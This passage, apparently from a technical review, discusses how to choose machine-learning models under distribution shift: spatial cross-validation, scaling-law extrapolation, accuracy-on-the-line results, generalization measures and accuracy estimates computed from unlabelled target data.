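Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore want the split to depend on the area to be predicted. Their method measures how far each point on the map is from its nearest plot, then tries to choose folds so that the distances from withheld plots to their nearest training plots have a similar distribution. Suppose plots in a cluster are 1 kilometre apart, while a typical point on the map is 20 kilometres from any plot. Random folds would test predictions over about 1 kilometre and large blocks might test them over 50, but this method tries to test them over about 20.

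Researchers tested matched folds on simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value everywhere. They trained a random forest on 28 predictors, repeated the simulation 100 times, and compared four layouts of plots: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a region outside the area to be mapped. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates for the first three layouts.

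For the fourth, the only full extrapolation, both the blocked and the matched folds overestimated accuracy. The distances in the matched folds were much closer to the real ones than those in random folds, but geographic distance is only a proxy for difficulty, and the new region contained combinations of climate and vegetation that no fold could reproduce. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting the map to places whose predictor values are no more unusual than those encountered during cross-validation. This makes the accuracy estimate more trustworthy but removes the predictions that someone who has to extrapolate needs.

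The dispute is about estimating the error of one map, but choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates correctly. The ranking would stay the same if a split understated every candidate's error by the same amount. There is little reason to expect equal understatement, because a flexible model gains more from close neighbours in the training data, as the local average did in the worked example. The simulation used only one type of model, so it doesn't test the ranking.

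### From the next block to the ones beyond

All these methods assume that the model with the lowest error just beyond the data will also have the lowest error further out. In the worked example, suppose the system saturates and y stays at 26 from x = 13 onwards. The line is still closer than the local average at every point from 13 to 16, so forward cross-validation selected the better model for the next block. At x = 17 the line predicts 32.2 and is off by 6.2, while the local average is off by 5. By x = 24 the line is off by 19. No way of splitting the twelve measurements would reveal the saturation, because they contain no sign of it.

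A practitioner can at least check whether the ranking is stable within the data. After training on x = 1 to 4 alone, the line has an error of 2.0 on each of the next two blocks, while the local average's error grows from 4.5 to 12.5. If two candidates had swapped places between the second block and the third, there would be little reason to trust their ranking in a fourth. This check leaves less data for training, since the shortest training range has to leave room for several later blocks.

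No data split can test how a model extrapolates along an input that never varied in the data. Loftis and colleagues checked their search method by having it rediscover a known conductivity formula from that formula's own outputs, and the result reached an R² of 0.946. But every material in the data was at 300 kelvin, so sorting the materials by any column and splitting them could not reveal an error in how the rediscovered formula depends on temperature. Conductivity is proportional to 1/T in the known formula, where T is the temperature, and to 1/T^(7/3) in the rediscovered one. Doubling the temperature would therefore halve the conductivity according to the known formula and divide it by about five according to the rediscovered one.

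### Choosing a formula for the loss of larger language models

Developers of language models routinely extrapolate. They train many small models, fit a scaling law (a formula for the prediction error, or loss), and use it to plan a far more expensive training run. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared three such formulas at several distances from the data, so its results come closest to a direct test of the assumption behind forward splits.

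Write N for the number of parameters in the model and D for the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. The widely used Chinchilla law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where the other letters are fitted constants and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. This law treats the benefits of size and data as separate. Videau and colleagues found that in real runs, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects imply. Their Skaling law adds one exponent, k, to allow for this:

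L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, it is the Chinchilla law again. The third candidate, the Farseer law, has nine fitted constants.

They fitted all three to two collections of training runs, 404 public ones and 134 of their own, after withholding the largest models and the longest training runs. They also tested extrapolation to larger models and more data at once, using runs that required even more computation. In their own collection, those runs used about ten times the computation of the largest run in the main grid. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true loss.

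| Runs and formula | Interpolation | Larger models | More data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public runs, Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Public runs, Farseer | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Public runs, Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Own runs, Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Own runs, Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Own runs, Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

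Skaling has the lowest error in every column, so choosing a formula by any of the nearer tests would have given the best one for the furthest test. Among the other formulas, Chinchilla had lower error than Farseer on all three nearer tests, but Farseer had lower error on the furthest runs in both collections. This reversal is weak evidence. The two are practically tied on the public runs. On the other collection the gap is 1.2 points, about as much as Farseer's error varied between repeated fits, and the test has only three runs.

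Changing the variable that defines "forward" made a bigger difference. In another test on the public runs, Videau and colleagues grouped the runs by the ratio of tokens to parameters and withheld the eight in each group that used the most compute. Skaling again had the lowest error, at 0.60 percent. Farseer's error was 0.80 percent and Chinchilla's was 2.34 percent, although Chinchilla had been clearly more accurate than Farseer when they withheld the largest models or the longest training runs. A developer choosing between Farseer and Chinchilla would have got opposite answers from two reasonable forward splits of the same data.

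Videau and colleagues also fitted the formulas to only the runs that used less compute and to two further datasets, for seven comparisons in all. The formula with the lowest interpolation error also had the lowest error on larger models in five of the seven, on more data in six, and on both together in all four that tested this. In the exceptions, the differences in error were smaller than the variation between repeated fits.

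They conclude that a good interpolation fit is not enough to validate a scaling law. Their figures support this more for the size of the error than for the ranking of the formulas. On their own runs, Chinchilla's error was 2.5 times Skaling's in interpolation and more than 7 times Skaling's on the furthest runs, a increase that the interpolation R² of 0.992 did not indicate. Skaling had the lower error in both cases, but the conditions were unusually favourable for ranking by interpolation error. The data were smooth and precise, the formulas were designed for this kind of extrapolation, and two of them differ by a single exponent.

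Developers also use these laws far beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would need nearly 5,000 times the computation of the largest run in the public grid. For a run of that size, the recommended ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla law fitted to the public runs, and between 20 and 40 under Skaling.

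## Scores computed from the training regime alone

Refitting every candidate for a data split takes a lot of compute when the candidates are large neural networks, and it is impossible when someone else trained them on data the practitioner doesn't have. It takes less compute to score each trained network using only labelled data from the training regime. The score may be validation accuracy or a property of the network itself, such as the size of its weights.

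Researchers usually test such scores by training or collecting many models, computing the score for each, and correlating the scores with the models' accuracy on labelled target data. Each target dataset is only one example of a shift, no matter how many models the study includes, so a high correlation on it is weak evidence that the score will predict accuracy under a new shift.

A high correlation across a pool of models is also weak evidence that a score can distinguish among the few best. Suppose the score has a linear correlation of 0.95 with target accuracy across the whole pool, but its standard deviation among the best candidates is only a tenth as large. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among those candidates is about 0.29.

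### Accuracy on the line

In the best-known study of this kind, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's validation accuracy, which they call in-distribution accuracy, against its accuracy in a target regime. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, yet on many datasets they lay close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the line had an R² of 0.995 on a newly collected set of similar photographs and 0.990 on photographs with artificial fog. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984.

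The line is clearest when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. On a line through the origin with slope 0.7, validation accuracies of 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent correspond to target accuracies of about 72, 82, 88 and 95 percent. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't affect which one a practitioner would choose.

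Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the training settings moved models along the line without changing the line itself. If this were always true, the practitioner could choose the model with the highest validation accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Two classes form round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the target regime the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the second moves to the opposite point, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

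Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(training-regime accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖).

The first term is the line, and the second is usually tiny when there are many inputs, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a target accuracy near 88 percent, their bound limits the second term's effect, with 95 percent probability, to about 2.8 percentage points for 100 inputs and 0.09 points for 100,000. But the bound holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. If Δ points along a feature that some models use and others ignore, the second term can be large and differ between models.

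### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. Models with 95 percent validation accuracy scored from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

Another exception was random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. The R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This agrees with an extension of their theory, in which the linear relationship holds if the shift rescales the spread of the data equally in all directions but may not hold otherwise.

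The line relating validation accuracy to target accuracy is sometimes different for networks pretrained on other data. For photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, pretrained networks fell on a different line from networks trained from scratch, with an R² of 0.881 for the pretrained networks and 0.536 for the others. In a pool that mixes the two, models with equal validation accuracy may have quite different target accuracies.

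Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how general the line is. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies of nine types of network, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on other image datasets. This gave 172 pairs of training and target datasets. Some pairs showed the rising line. In others, the models had nearly the same validation accuracy, often close to 100 percent, but very different target accuracies. In a third group every model failed in the target regime, and in a fourth the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

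Averaging over the tasks hides most of this variety. The nine network types rank in almost the same order by average validation error as by average target error. However, ViT-B and ResNet50 both had an average validation error of 12.4 percent, while their target errors were 38.4 and 40.6 percent.

Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling trend, in which models with higher validation accuracy systematically did worse in the target regime. They therefore recommend maximising validation accuracy, even though it often fails to separate the candidates. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found falling trends on several real datasets. They point out that selecting by validation performance in those cases will necessarily miss the best models.

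### How a misleading cue reverses the ranking

Both results are possible because the trend depends on how the models in the pool differ. For example, in Colored MNIST, the benchmark of coloured digits described earlier, colour matches the label in 85 percent of the pooled training data but only 10 percent of the reversed target domain, while shape matches at most 75 percent in both.

Suppose a model follows colour on a random share w of the images and shape on the rest, and its shape-based answers are right with probability s. Its accuracy is then (1 − w)s + 0.85w in the training regime and (1 − w)s + 0.10w in the target regime. The table applies these formulas to six invented models.

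| Model | s | w | Validation accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 58.0% | 50.5% |
| B | 0.62 | 0.10 | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 71.5% | 64.0% |
| D | 0.75 | 0.10 | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| E | 0.75 | 0.15 | 76.5% | 65.3% |
| F | 0.75 | 0.20 | 77.0% | 62.0% |

Models A to D differ only in how well they recognise shapes, so validation accuracy and target accuracy rise together. Models D to F recognise shapes equally well but rely increasingly on colour, and their target accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point of validation accuracy they gain. The rank correlation over all six models is 0.6, but F has the highest validation accuracy, and choosing it gives a regret of 6.5 points. Adding more weak models like A would raise the correlation without improving the choice.

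Networks trained by similar recipes may have mostly differences of the first kind, while a more varied pool may also have differences of the second. This is a plausible reason why Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling trends and Teney and colleagues did. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, also attribute the falling trends to a more diverse selection of models.

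### Groups hidden in an average

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even when models with higher accuracy in the training regime are also more accurate on the target data overall, they can be less accurate on part of it. Suppose 70 percent of the target photographs show animals by day and 30 percent by night. One model is right on 80 percent of the day images and 50 percent of the night images, and another is right on 90 percent and 40 percent. The second has the higher overall accuracy, 75 percent against 71, but is worse for someone who needs it at night.

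To find such groups, they recorded which target examples each of several hundred to several thousand models classified correctly. They then searched for the group of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with validation accuracy. Trying every group would take too long, so they gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusted the weights to lower the correlation. They used one set of models to find the groups and another to measure the final correlations. The table shows the largest groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

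| Target data | Examples | Largest group with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

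On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full target set and −0.60 in the large group. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random groups. It was near zero in groups of the most frequently misclassified examples, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The wild-animal group contained partly hidden animals and infrared images. The examples left out of it, such as a daylight photograph with a bobcat in the centre, looked more like the training data.

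The group sizes probably overstate how many individual examples favour weaker models. The search measures average accuracy over a group, so a group can include many examples on which validation accuracy makes no difference. Mislabelled examples could also contribute, because in a two-class task a model scores on them only by making a mistake, which better models do less often. The search uses target labels, so a practitioner cannot run it before choosing a model. Even if accuracy rises with validation accuracy on a mixed benchmark, it may not do so in a target regime made up mainly of one kind of example.

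### Candidates with nearly equal validation accuracy

Practitioners usually have to choose among good models that are hard to tell apart. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this situation. The team extracted 1,000 vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, from each of three larger existing networks and tested all 3,000 on eight altered or unusual versions of ImageNet.

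Within each group of 1,000, validation accuracy varied by between 0.56 and 2.25 points. Target accuracy varied by 3.8 points on average across the datasets and groups, and by as much as 11.85 points on one shift. Validation accuracy only moderately predicted the ranking by target accuracy, and did so best on the mildest shift. For one group, Ho and colleagues picked the design with the highest validation accuracy at each of 30 model sizes, but these designs were generally not the best in the target regimes.

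A weak correlation is expected when validation accuracies are so close together, and it doesn't contradict a line fitted to models of every quality. The 3,000 designs also share the weights of only three trained networks, so the result might differ for networks trained separately.

They also tested scores meant to predict a design's performance without training it. They compared each score with target accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of designs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best of these scores had an average correlation of 0.34. The network's parameter count had an average of 0.36, which means that the larger network was better in roughly 68 percent of pairs. Both correlations varied so much between datasets that the difference between them means little, but the elaborate scores clearly offered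 no advantage over size.

### Norms, margins, sharpness and calibration

Other scores describe the trained network in more detail. Most come from research on ordinary generalization, where the aim is to predict how much accuracy a network will lose between its training data and new data from the same source.

A norm measures the size of the weights, for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Small norms limit how fast the network's output can change, much as a complexity penalty favours simpler formulas in symbolic regression, so researchers expected them to help. But networks that make identical predictions can have different norms. Many networks use units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights and offsets feeding a layer of such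 units by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 changes the sum of squares but not the predictions.

A classification margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. An input with a larger margin has to change more before the predicted class changes. Researchers often use the 10th percentile of the margins so that a few easy examples do not dominate. They may also divide it by a norm of the weights, because larger weights inflate the scores.

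Sharpness is the rise in training loss L when the weights θ move a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

L(θ + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖) − L(θ).

Other versions add random noise to the weights instead. A low score means that many nearby networks fit almost equally well. It may also mean that the network tolerates altered inputs. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W, adding a small δ to an input x has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W, so a network that tolerates such changes in its weights also tolerates that change in its input.

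The input-gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measures this tolerance more directly. If small independent noise with standard deviation τ is added to each coordinate of the input, the loss changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is approximately τ times this norm.

Calibration measures whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a network is 95 percent confident on a group of images and right on 90 percent of them, the gap is 5 percentage points. Overconfidence on familiar data might signal worse errors elsewhere.

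### A benchmark of forty measures

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested 40 such measures on 12,975 training runs. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They used degraded versions of the test images, with unchanged labels, as target regimes, and computed the measures from the original training data alone.

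Their target quantity is a gap, training accuracy minus accuracy on the degraded images. A network with 60 percent training accuracy and 55 percent target accuracy has a smaller gap (5 points) than one with 99 and 80 percent (19 points), so minimising the gap can favour the worse network. In their main comparison, however, they kept only runs with an average training loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified example adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total loss, so at most about 1.4 percent of the training examples can be misclassified in these runs. The network with the smallest gap is therefore within about 1.4 points of the highest accuracy on the degraded images.

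Nakai and colleagues compared runs of the same network type within 26 candidate pools. The table gives normalised regret, which is 0 for the run with the smallest gap in the pool and 1 for the run with the largest. Each rule picks the run with the lowest value of its measure, except for validation accuracy. The last column repeats the comparison without the limit on training loss.

| Selection by | Well-fitted runs | All runs |
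|---|---|---|
| Sharpness under random noise × distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss (cross-entropy) | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Inverse margin | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 0.370 |
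| Size of the weights | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| Distance from starting weights | 0.753 | 0.590 |

The first column is more useful for choosing an accurate network. In the second column, a rule can do well by picking a run that fits the training data badly. Validation accuracy is at a disadvantage there because it avoids such runs.

Among the well-fitted runs, three measures of sensitivity had lower average regret than validation accuracy. The advantage is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap (0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy) and many of the pools share network types and training runs. Nakai and colleagues also did not specify the limit on training loss in advance, and they describe the ranking as exploratory.

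Choosing networks with small norms did worse than choosing at random. Reversing the rule after seeing these results, to prefer the network that had moved furthest from its starting weights, would mean using target labels to decide whether high or low scores are better. Choosing by validation loss also did worse than random, although validation accuracy did well, so the choice between these two standard summaries of the same held-out data mattered more than the choice between sharpness and accuracy.

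Calibration error gave little information beyond training loss. When a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, its calibration error on those examples is close to one minus its average confidence, and training loss measures almost the same thing. Choosing a model by calibration error gave a regret of 0.206, which rose to 0.307 when Nakai and colleagues removed the part of the error that training loss and training error could predict.

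The measures were much less reliable for choosing between similar runs. When only one training setting varied, the highest average Kendall correlation with the gap under image corruptions was about 0.21, which means roughly 60 percent of pairs were ordered correctly. In one network type, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but did better when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, varied. The measures will therefore probably be of little help to a practitioner who has tuned mainly the learning rate.

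Validation accuracy may become less useful as the corruption grows. Its regret rose from 0.129 at the mildest level to 0.365 at the strongest, while sharpness's regret stayed between 0.049 and 0.138. But each level had only four to ten pools, and the set of pools varied between levels.

### Choosing a measure on one shift for use on another

If the best measure depends on the shift, one could test each measure on a shift with known labels and use the best one on the real target. Nakai and colleagues tested this approach with ten candidate pools and two versions of their degraded images. Version C contains separately corrupted images, and version P contains sequences in which the image changes step by step. For each pool, they used results from the other nine pools under one version to find the family of measures, such as norms or sharpness, with the lowest average regret. They then used the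 best measure in that family to choose a run for the other version.

| How the measure was chosen | C first, then P | P first, then C |
|---|---|---|
| By results on the other shift | 0.196 | 0.274 |
| By results on clean images | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| Always training loss | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Always calibration error | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| By results on the target shift, in the other pools | 0.211 | 0.249 |
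| Random run | 0.377 | 0.421 |

Choosing the measure by its results on another shift was much better than picking a run at random. But in both directions, choosing it by its results on clean images gave lower regret, and always using training loss did about as well or better. The test was also fairly easy, since both versions used Gaussian noise at the same severity.

Choosing the measure on the target shift itself, using the other nine pools, gave about the same regret (fifth row of the table), which suggests that the difference between the two shifts was not the main problem. Nine pools may be too few to identify a good measure, or the best measure may vary between network types. Choices transferred from C to P had an average regret of 0.081 on one network type and 0.315 on another.

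When the loss in accuracy from clean to degraded test images was measured instead, the same procedure again did better than random choice and worse than choosing the measure on clean images. A practitioner with labels for one artificial shift therefore has little reason to use them to choose among 36 measures.

### The geometry of a network's features

*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) ranks checkpoints, which are saved states of a network at different stages of training, by how the network arranges its training examples internally, without using target data. For each checkpoint, it takes the second-to-last layer's outputs on labelled examples and links two examples of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours.

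The score combines three properties of the resulting graphs. The first is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links, which reflects how many alternative paths connect the examples in a class. The second is a curvature that compares the neighbourhoods of linked examples. The third is a count of irregularities such as loops and separate fragments. The method learns their weights by requiring the score to barely change when the features are rotated or slightly disturbed, and to get worse when the class labels or features are shuffled.

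In the main test, Hazratian and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the newly collected photographs. The score, with its sign reversed because lower is better, had a rank correlation of 0.945 with target accuracy and selected the best checkpoint. The first property alone had a correlation of 0.913 and selected the same checkpoint, while curvature alone selected one that was 18.5 points worse.

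Their comparison leaves out validation accuracy. On this same shift, Miller and colleagues found a linear fit between validation and target accuracy with an R² of 0.995, and they also found that networks stay on such lines throughout training. Ordinary validation would probably have ranked these checkpoints very well, especially since the pool includes early, half-trained ones. So the result shows that the geometry of the features tracks accuracy, but not that it adds information beyond validation accuracy.

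On corrupted images, the correlation fell to 0.641 over 105 combinations of checkpoint and severity. The score uses no target data, so it is the same at every severity and ranks only 21 networks. Removing the requirement of stability under small disturbances left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.645, but the selected network's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 70.5 percent. One other test had 21 checkpoints from each of two runs. The rest had pools of five or six models, and a random pick from five is right a fifth of the time. Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge that the pools are small and that no score of this kind can detect a shift that leaves no trace in the training data.

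### Information beyond validation accuracy

A score can correlate with target accuracy merely because better networks have better scores. To check for this, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line predicting target accuracy from validation accuracy for each pair of datasets, then measured how well each of the other scores predicted the remaining errors. This is the right comparison for practitioners because they can always compute validation accuracy.

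Validation accuracy was the best single predictor from the training regime, and most of the others added little once it was known. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images and accuracy under adversarial attack (small changes designed to cause mistakes) both correlated with target accuracy, but mainly because they correlated with validation accuracy. Calibration on data from the training regime did not predict target accuracy overall. The correlation was strongly positive on the wild-animal photographs and strongly negative on satellite images, so without target labels a practitioner would not know whether to favour models with high or low calibration scores.

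One of the more useful additions was a network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning. This is easy to look up for a public network, but it can't distinguish between copies of the same network fine-tuned with different settings.

The largest gain came from labelled data outside the training regime. When a task had several other datasets, average accuracy on those predicted accuracy on the target better than validation accuracy did, and it added information that validation accuracy lacked. In DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than ordinary validation, which seems to conflict with this result. But DomainBed had to remove a domain from training to validate on it, whereas Wenzel and colleagues trained on one dataset and could use the others without losing training data. They also measured correlation over a wide range of networks instead of the regret of a single choice.

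The evidence for sharpness and input gradients is limited to artificial image degradation, much of it Gaussian noise. Validation accuracy is known to be a poor guide under this kind of shift, and there is a direct reason for sensitivity to matter, since noise perturbs the input. If sensors are expected to be noisier, the input-gradient norm is a reasonable way to choose between networks with similar validation accuracy. None of these studies gives a comparable reason to prefer the less sensitive network when the data come from a new hospital or a cue's relation to the label reverses, because a model can be insensitive to small input changes and still rely on a misleading colour.

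## Scores computed from unlabelled target inputs

A score that uses only the training regime ranks the candidates in the same order for every target regime. Scoring each candidate's predictions on unlabelled target inputs allows the ranking to change with the target. The inputs do not determine their labels, so each score relies on an assumption that some property of a model's predictions is related to how often they are right.

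Most of these scores are for classifiers, which give each class a probability and predict the most probable class. The probability of the predicted class is called the model's confidence.

### Confidence and thresholds

The simplest score is the average confidence over the n target inputs,

AC = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ),

where c(x) is the confidence at input x. It equals the expected accuracy if the model is calibrated in the target regime, but networks are often overconfident there. A common correction uses only the change in confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, write this difference of confidences as

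DoC = validation accuracy − (AC on validation data − AC on target inputs),

which assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does.

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, which counts the inputs with confidence above a threshold instead of averaging the confidences. The practitioner chooses the threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target inputs above the same threshold.

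Suppose model A is right on eight of ten validation examples in a two-class task. Its confidences on them are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.70 matches the validation accuracy, because eight confidences exceed it. The two examples below the threshold need not be the two errors, since only the counts have to match. On ten target inputs, the confidences are 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.53. Six exceed 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60 percent. Average confidence gives 76 percent, and the difference of confidences gives 73 percent.

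Model B relies on a misleading cue, like the colour in Colored MNIST. It is right on nine of ten validation examples, with a confidence of 0.97 on nine and 0.55 on the tenth. The cue is as common in the target regime as before, so B's confidences stay the same. But the cue's relation to the label has reversed, so B is right on only one input in ten. Thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences both estimate B's accuracy at 90 percent, and average confidence gives 93 percent. If A's true accuracy is 60 percent, choosing by any of the three scores picks B, for a regret of 50 points.

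### Agreement between models

The agreement of two models is the share of target inputs for which they predict the same class. Jiang and colleagues gave a reason why agreement should track accuracy. If, for each input in a group, a share q of many similarly trained networks predicts class 1 and the rest predict class 2, two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If a share q of the inputs also belongs to class 1, a randomly chosen network is wrong with the same probability. With q = 0.9, both probabilities are 18 percent.

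This equality depends on the networks being calibrated as a group. If only 60 percent of those inputs belong to class 1, the networks still disagree 18 percent of the time, but their error rate is 42 percent.

Baek and colleagues found a related pattern in 2022, which they called agreement on the line. Where validation and target accuracy follow the straight line described in the last section, agreement between neural networks follows nearly the same line. The practitioner can fit it without target labels,

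Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(validation agreement) + b,

and then put each model's validation accuracy into the same formula. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a validation accuracy of 95 percent gives an estimated target accuracy of about 85 percent, and 90 percent gives about 77 percent.

These estimates are useful for deciding whether any model is good enough to deploy. But when a is positive, they always rank the models in the same order as validation accuracy, so they cannot improve the choice. A more elaborate version solves for each model's accuracy from its agreement with every other model, which can change the order.

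### Spread across classes

A model may be confident and still assign almost every input to one class. Dispersion scores are meant to detect this. One is the entropy of the average prediction p̄, −Σ p̄ⱼ ln p̄ⱼ, which is highest when p̄ gives every class the same probability.

The nuclear norm combines spread with confidence. Put the predictions in a matrix P with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the k classes. The score is

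‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, k) · n),

where ‖P‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches vectors in different directions. The table gives three scores for four inputs and two classes.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Class entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
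| 50 percent for each class every time | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

MaNo, another matrix norm, normalises each row of outputs, giving entries q, and then computes ((1/nk) Σ q⁴)^(1/4). The fourth power gives most of the weight to near-certain predictions. Other scores use the network's internal features, or measure how much probability must be moved to turn the target predictions into the label distribution of the validation data.

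Swapping two columns of P leaves its singular values unchanged. In a two-class task, a model and its exact opposite therefore have the same nuclear norm, average confidence and class entropy, although their accuracies sum to 100 percent. Like thresholded confidence, these scores cannot detect model B's failure.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these scores. It covers 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets, 27 of images and two of text. Four of the datasets contain artificially blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. In three others, the target is a subgroup for which a usually reliable cue is wrong, such as blond men in a collection where most blond people are women. The rest include images with new drawing styles or backgrounds, images from new camera locations or hospitals, and newly collected photographs.

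For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy. Earlier papers often did this only among models with the same architecture and mostly reported correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues included different architectures, as a practitioner's pool of models usually would. The table shows their average results for each type of shift.

| Method | Corruptions (4) | Other shifts (22) | Misleading subgroups (3) | All |
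|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.85 | 0.59 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| Feature dispersion | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Optimal transport | 0.76 | 0.45 | −0.89 | 0.36 |
| MaNo | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
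| Difference of confidences | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Energy | −0.60 | −0.36 | 0.07 | −0.34 |

Neighbourhood invariance is the share of slightly altered copies of an input that keep its predicted class. Yu and colleagues did not test it on the text data. The energy score, computed from the model's raw outputs, was mostly negatively correlated with performance on the target data, and a practitioner without labels would not have known to reverse the ranking.

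Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers used most often, but not reliably on natural shifts. There were exceptions, however. Only two of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on a smaller version of the corrupted ImageNet photographs, while nine did on photographs with new backgrounds. They suggest that new backgrounds change the inputs but mostly not the relation between inputs and labels. Whether that relation changes may matter more than whether the shift is artificial.

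Every input in these subgroup targets has the same label, so a perfect model would predict a single class. Optimal transport penalises such a model because the validation data contain both classes. The confidence scores have a different problem. They probably fail because the models are confidently wrong, as model B was. To check whether having a single class was enough to cause the failure, Yu and colleagues ranked models on one class at a time in PACS, where there was no strong misleading cue. Five methods that do not depend on class diversity, including thresholded confidence and agreement, had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

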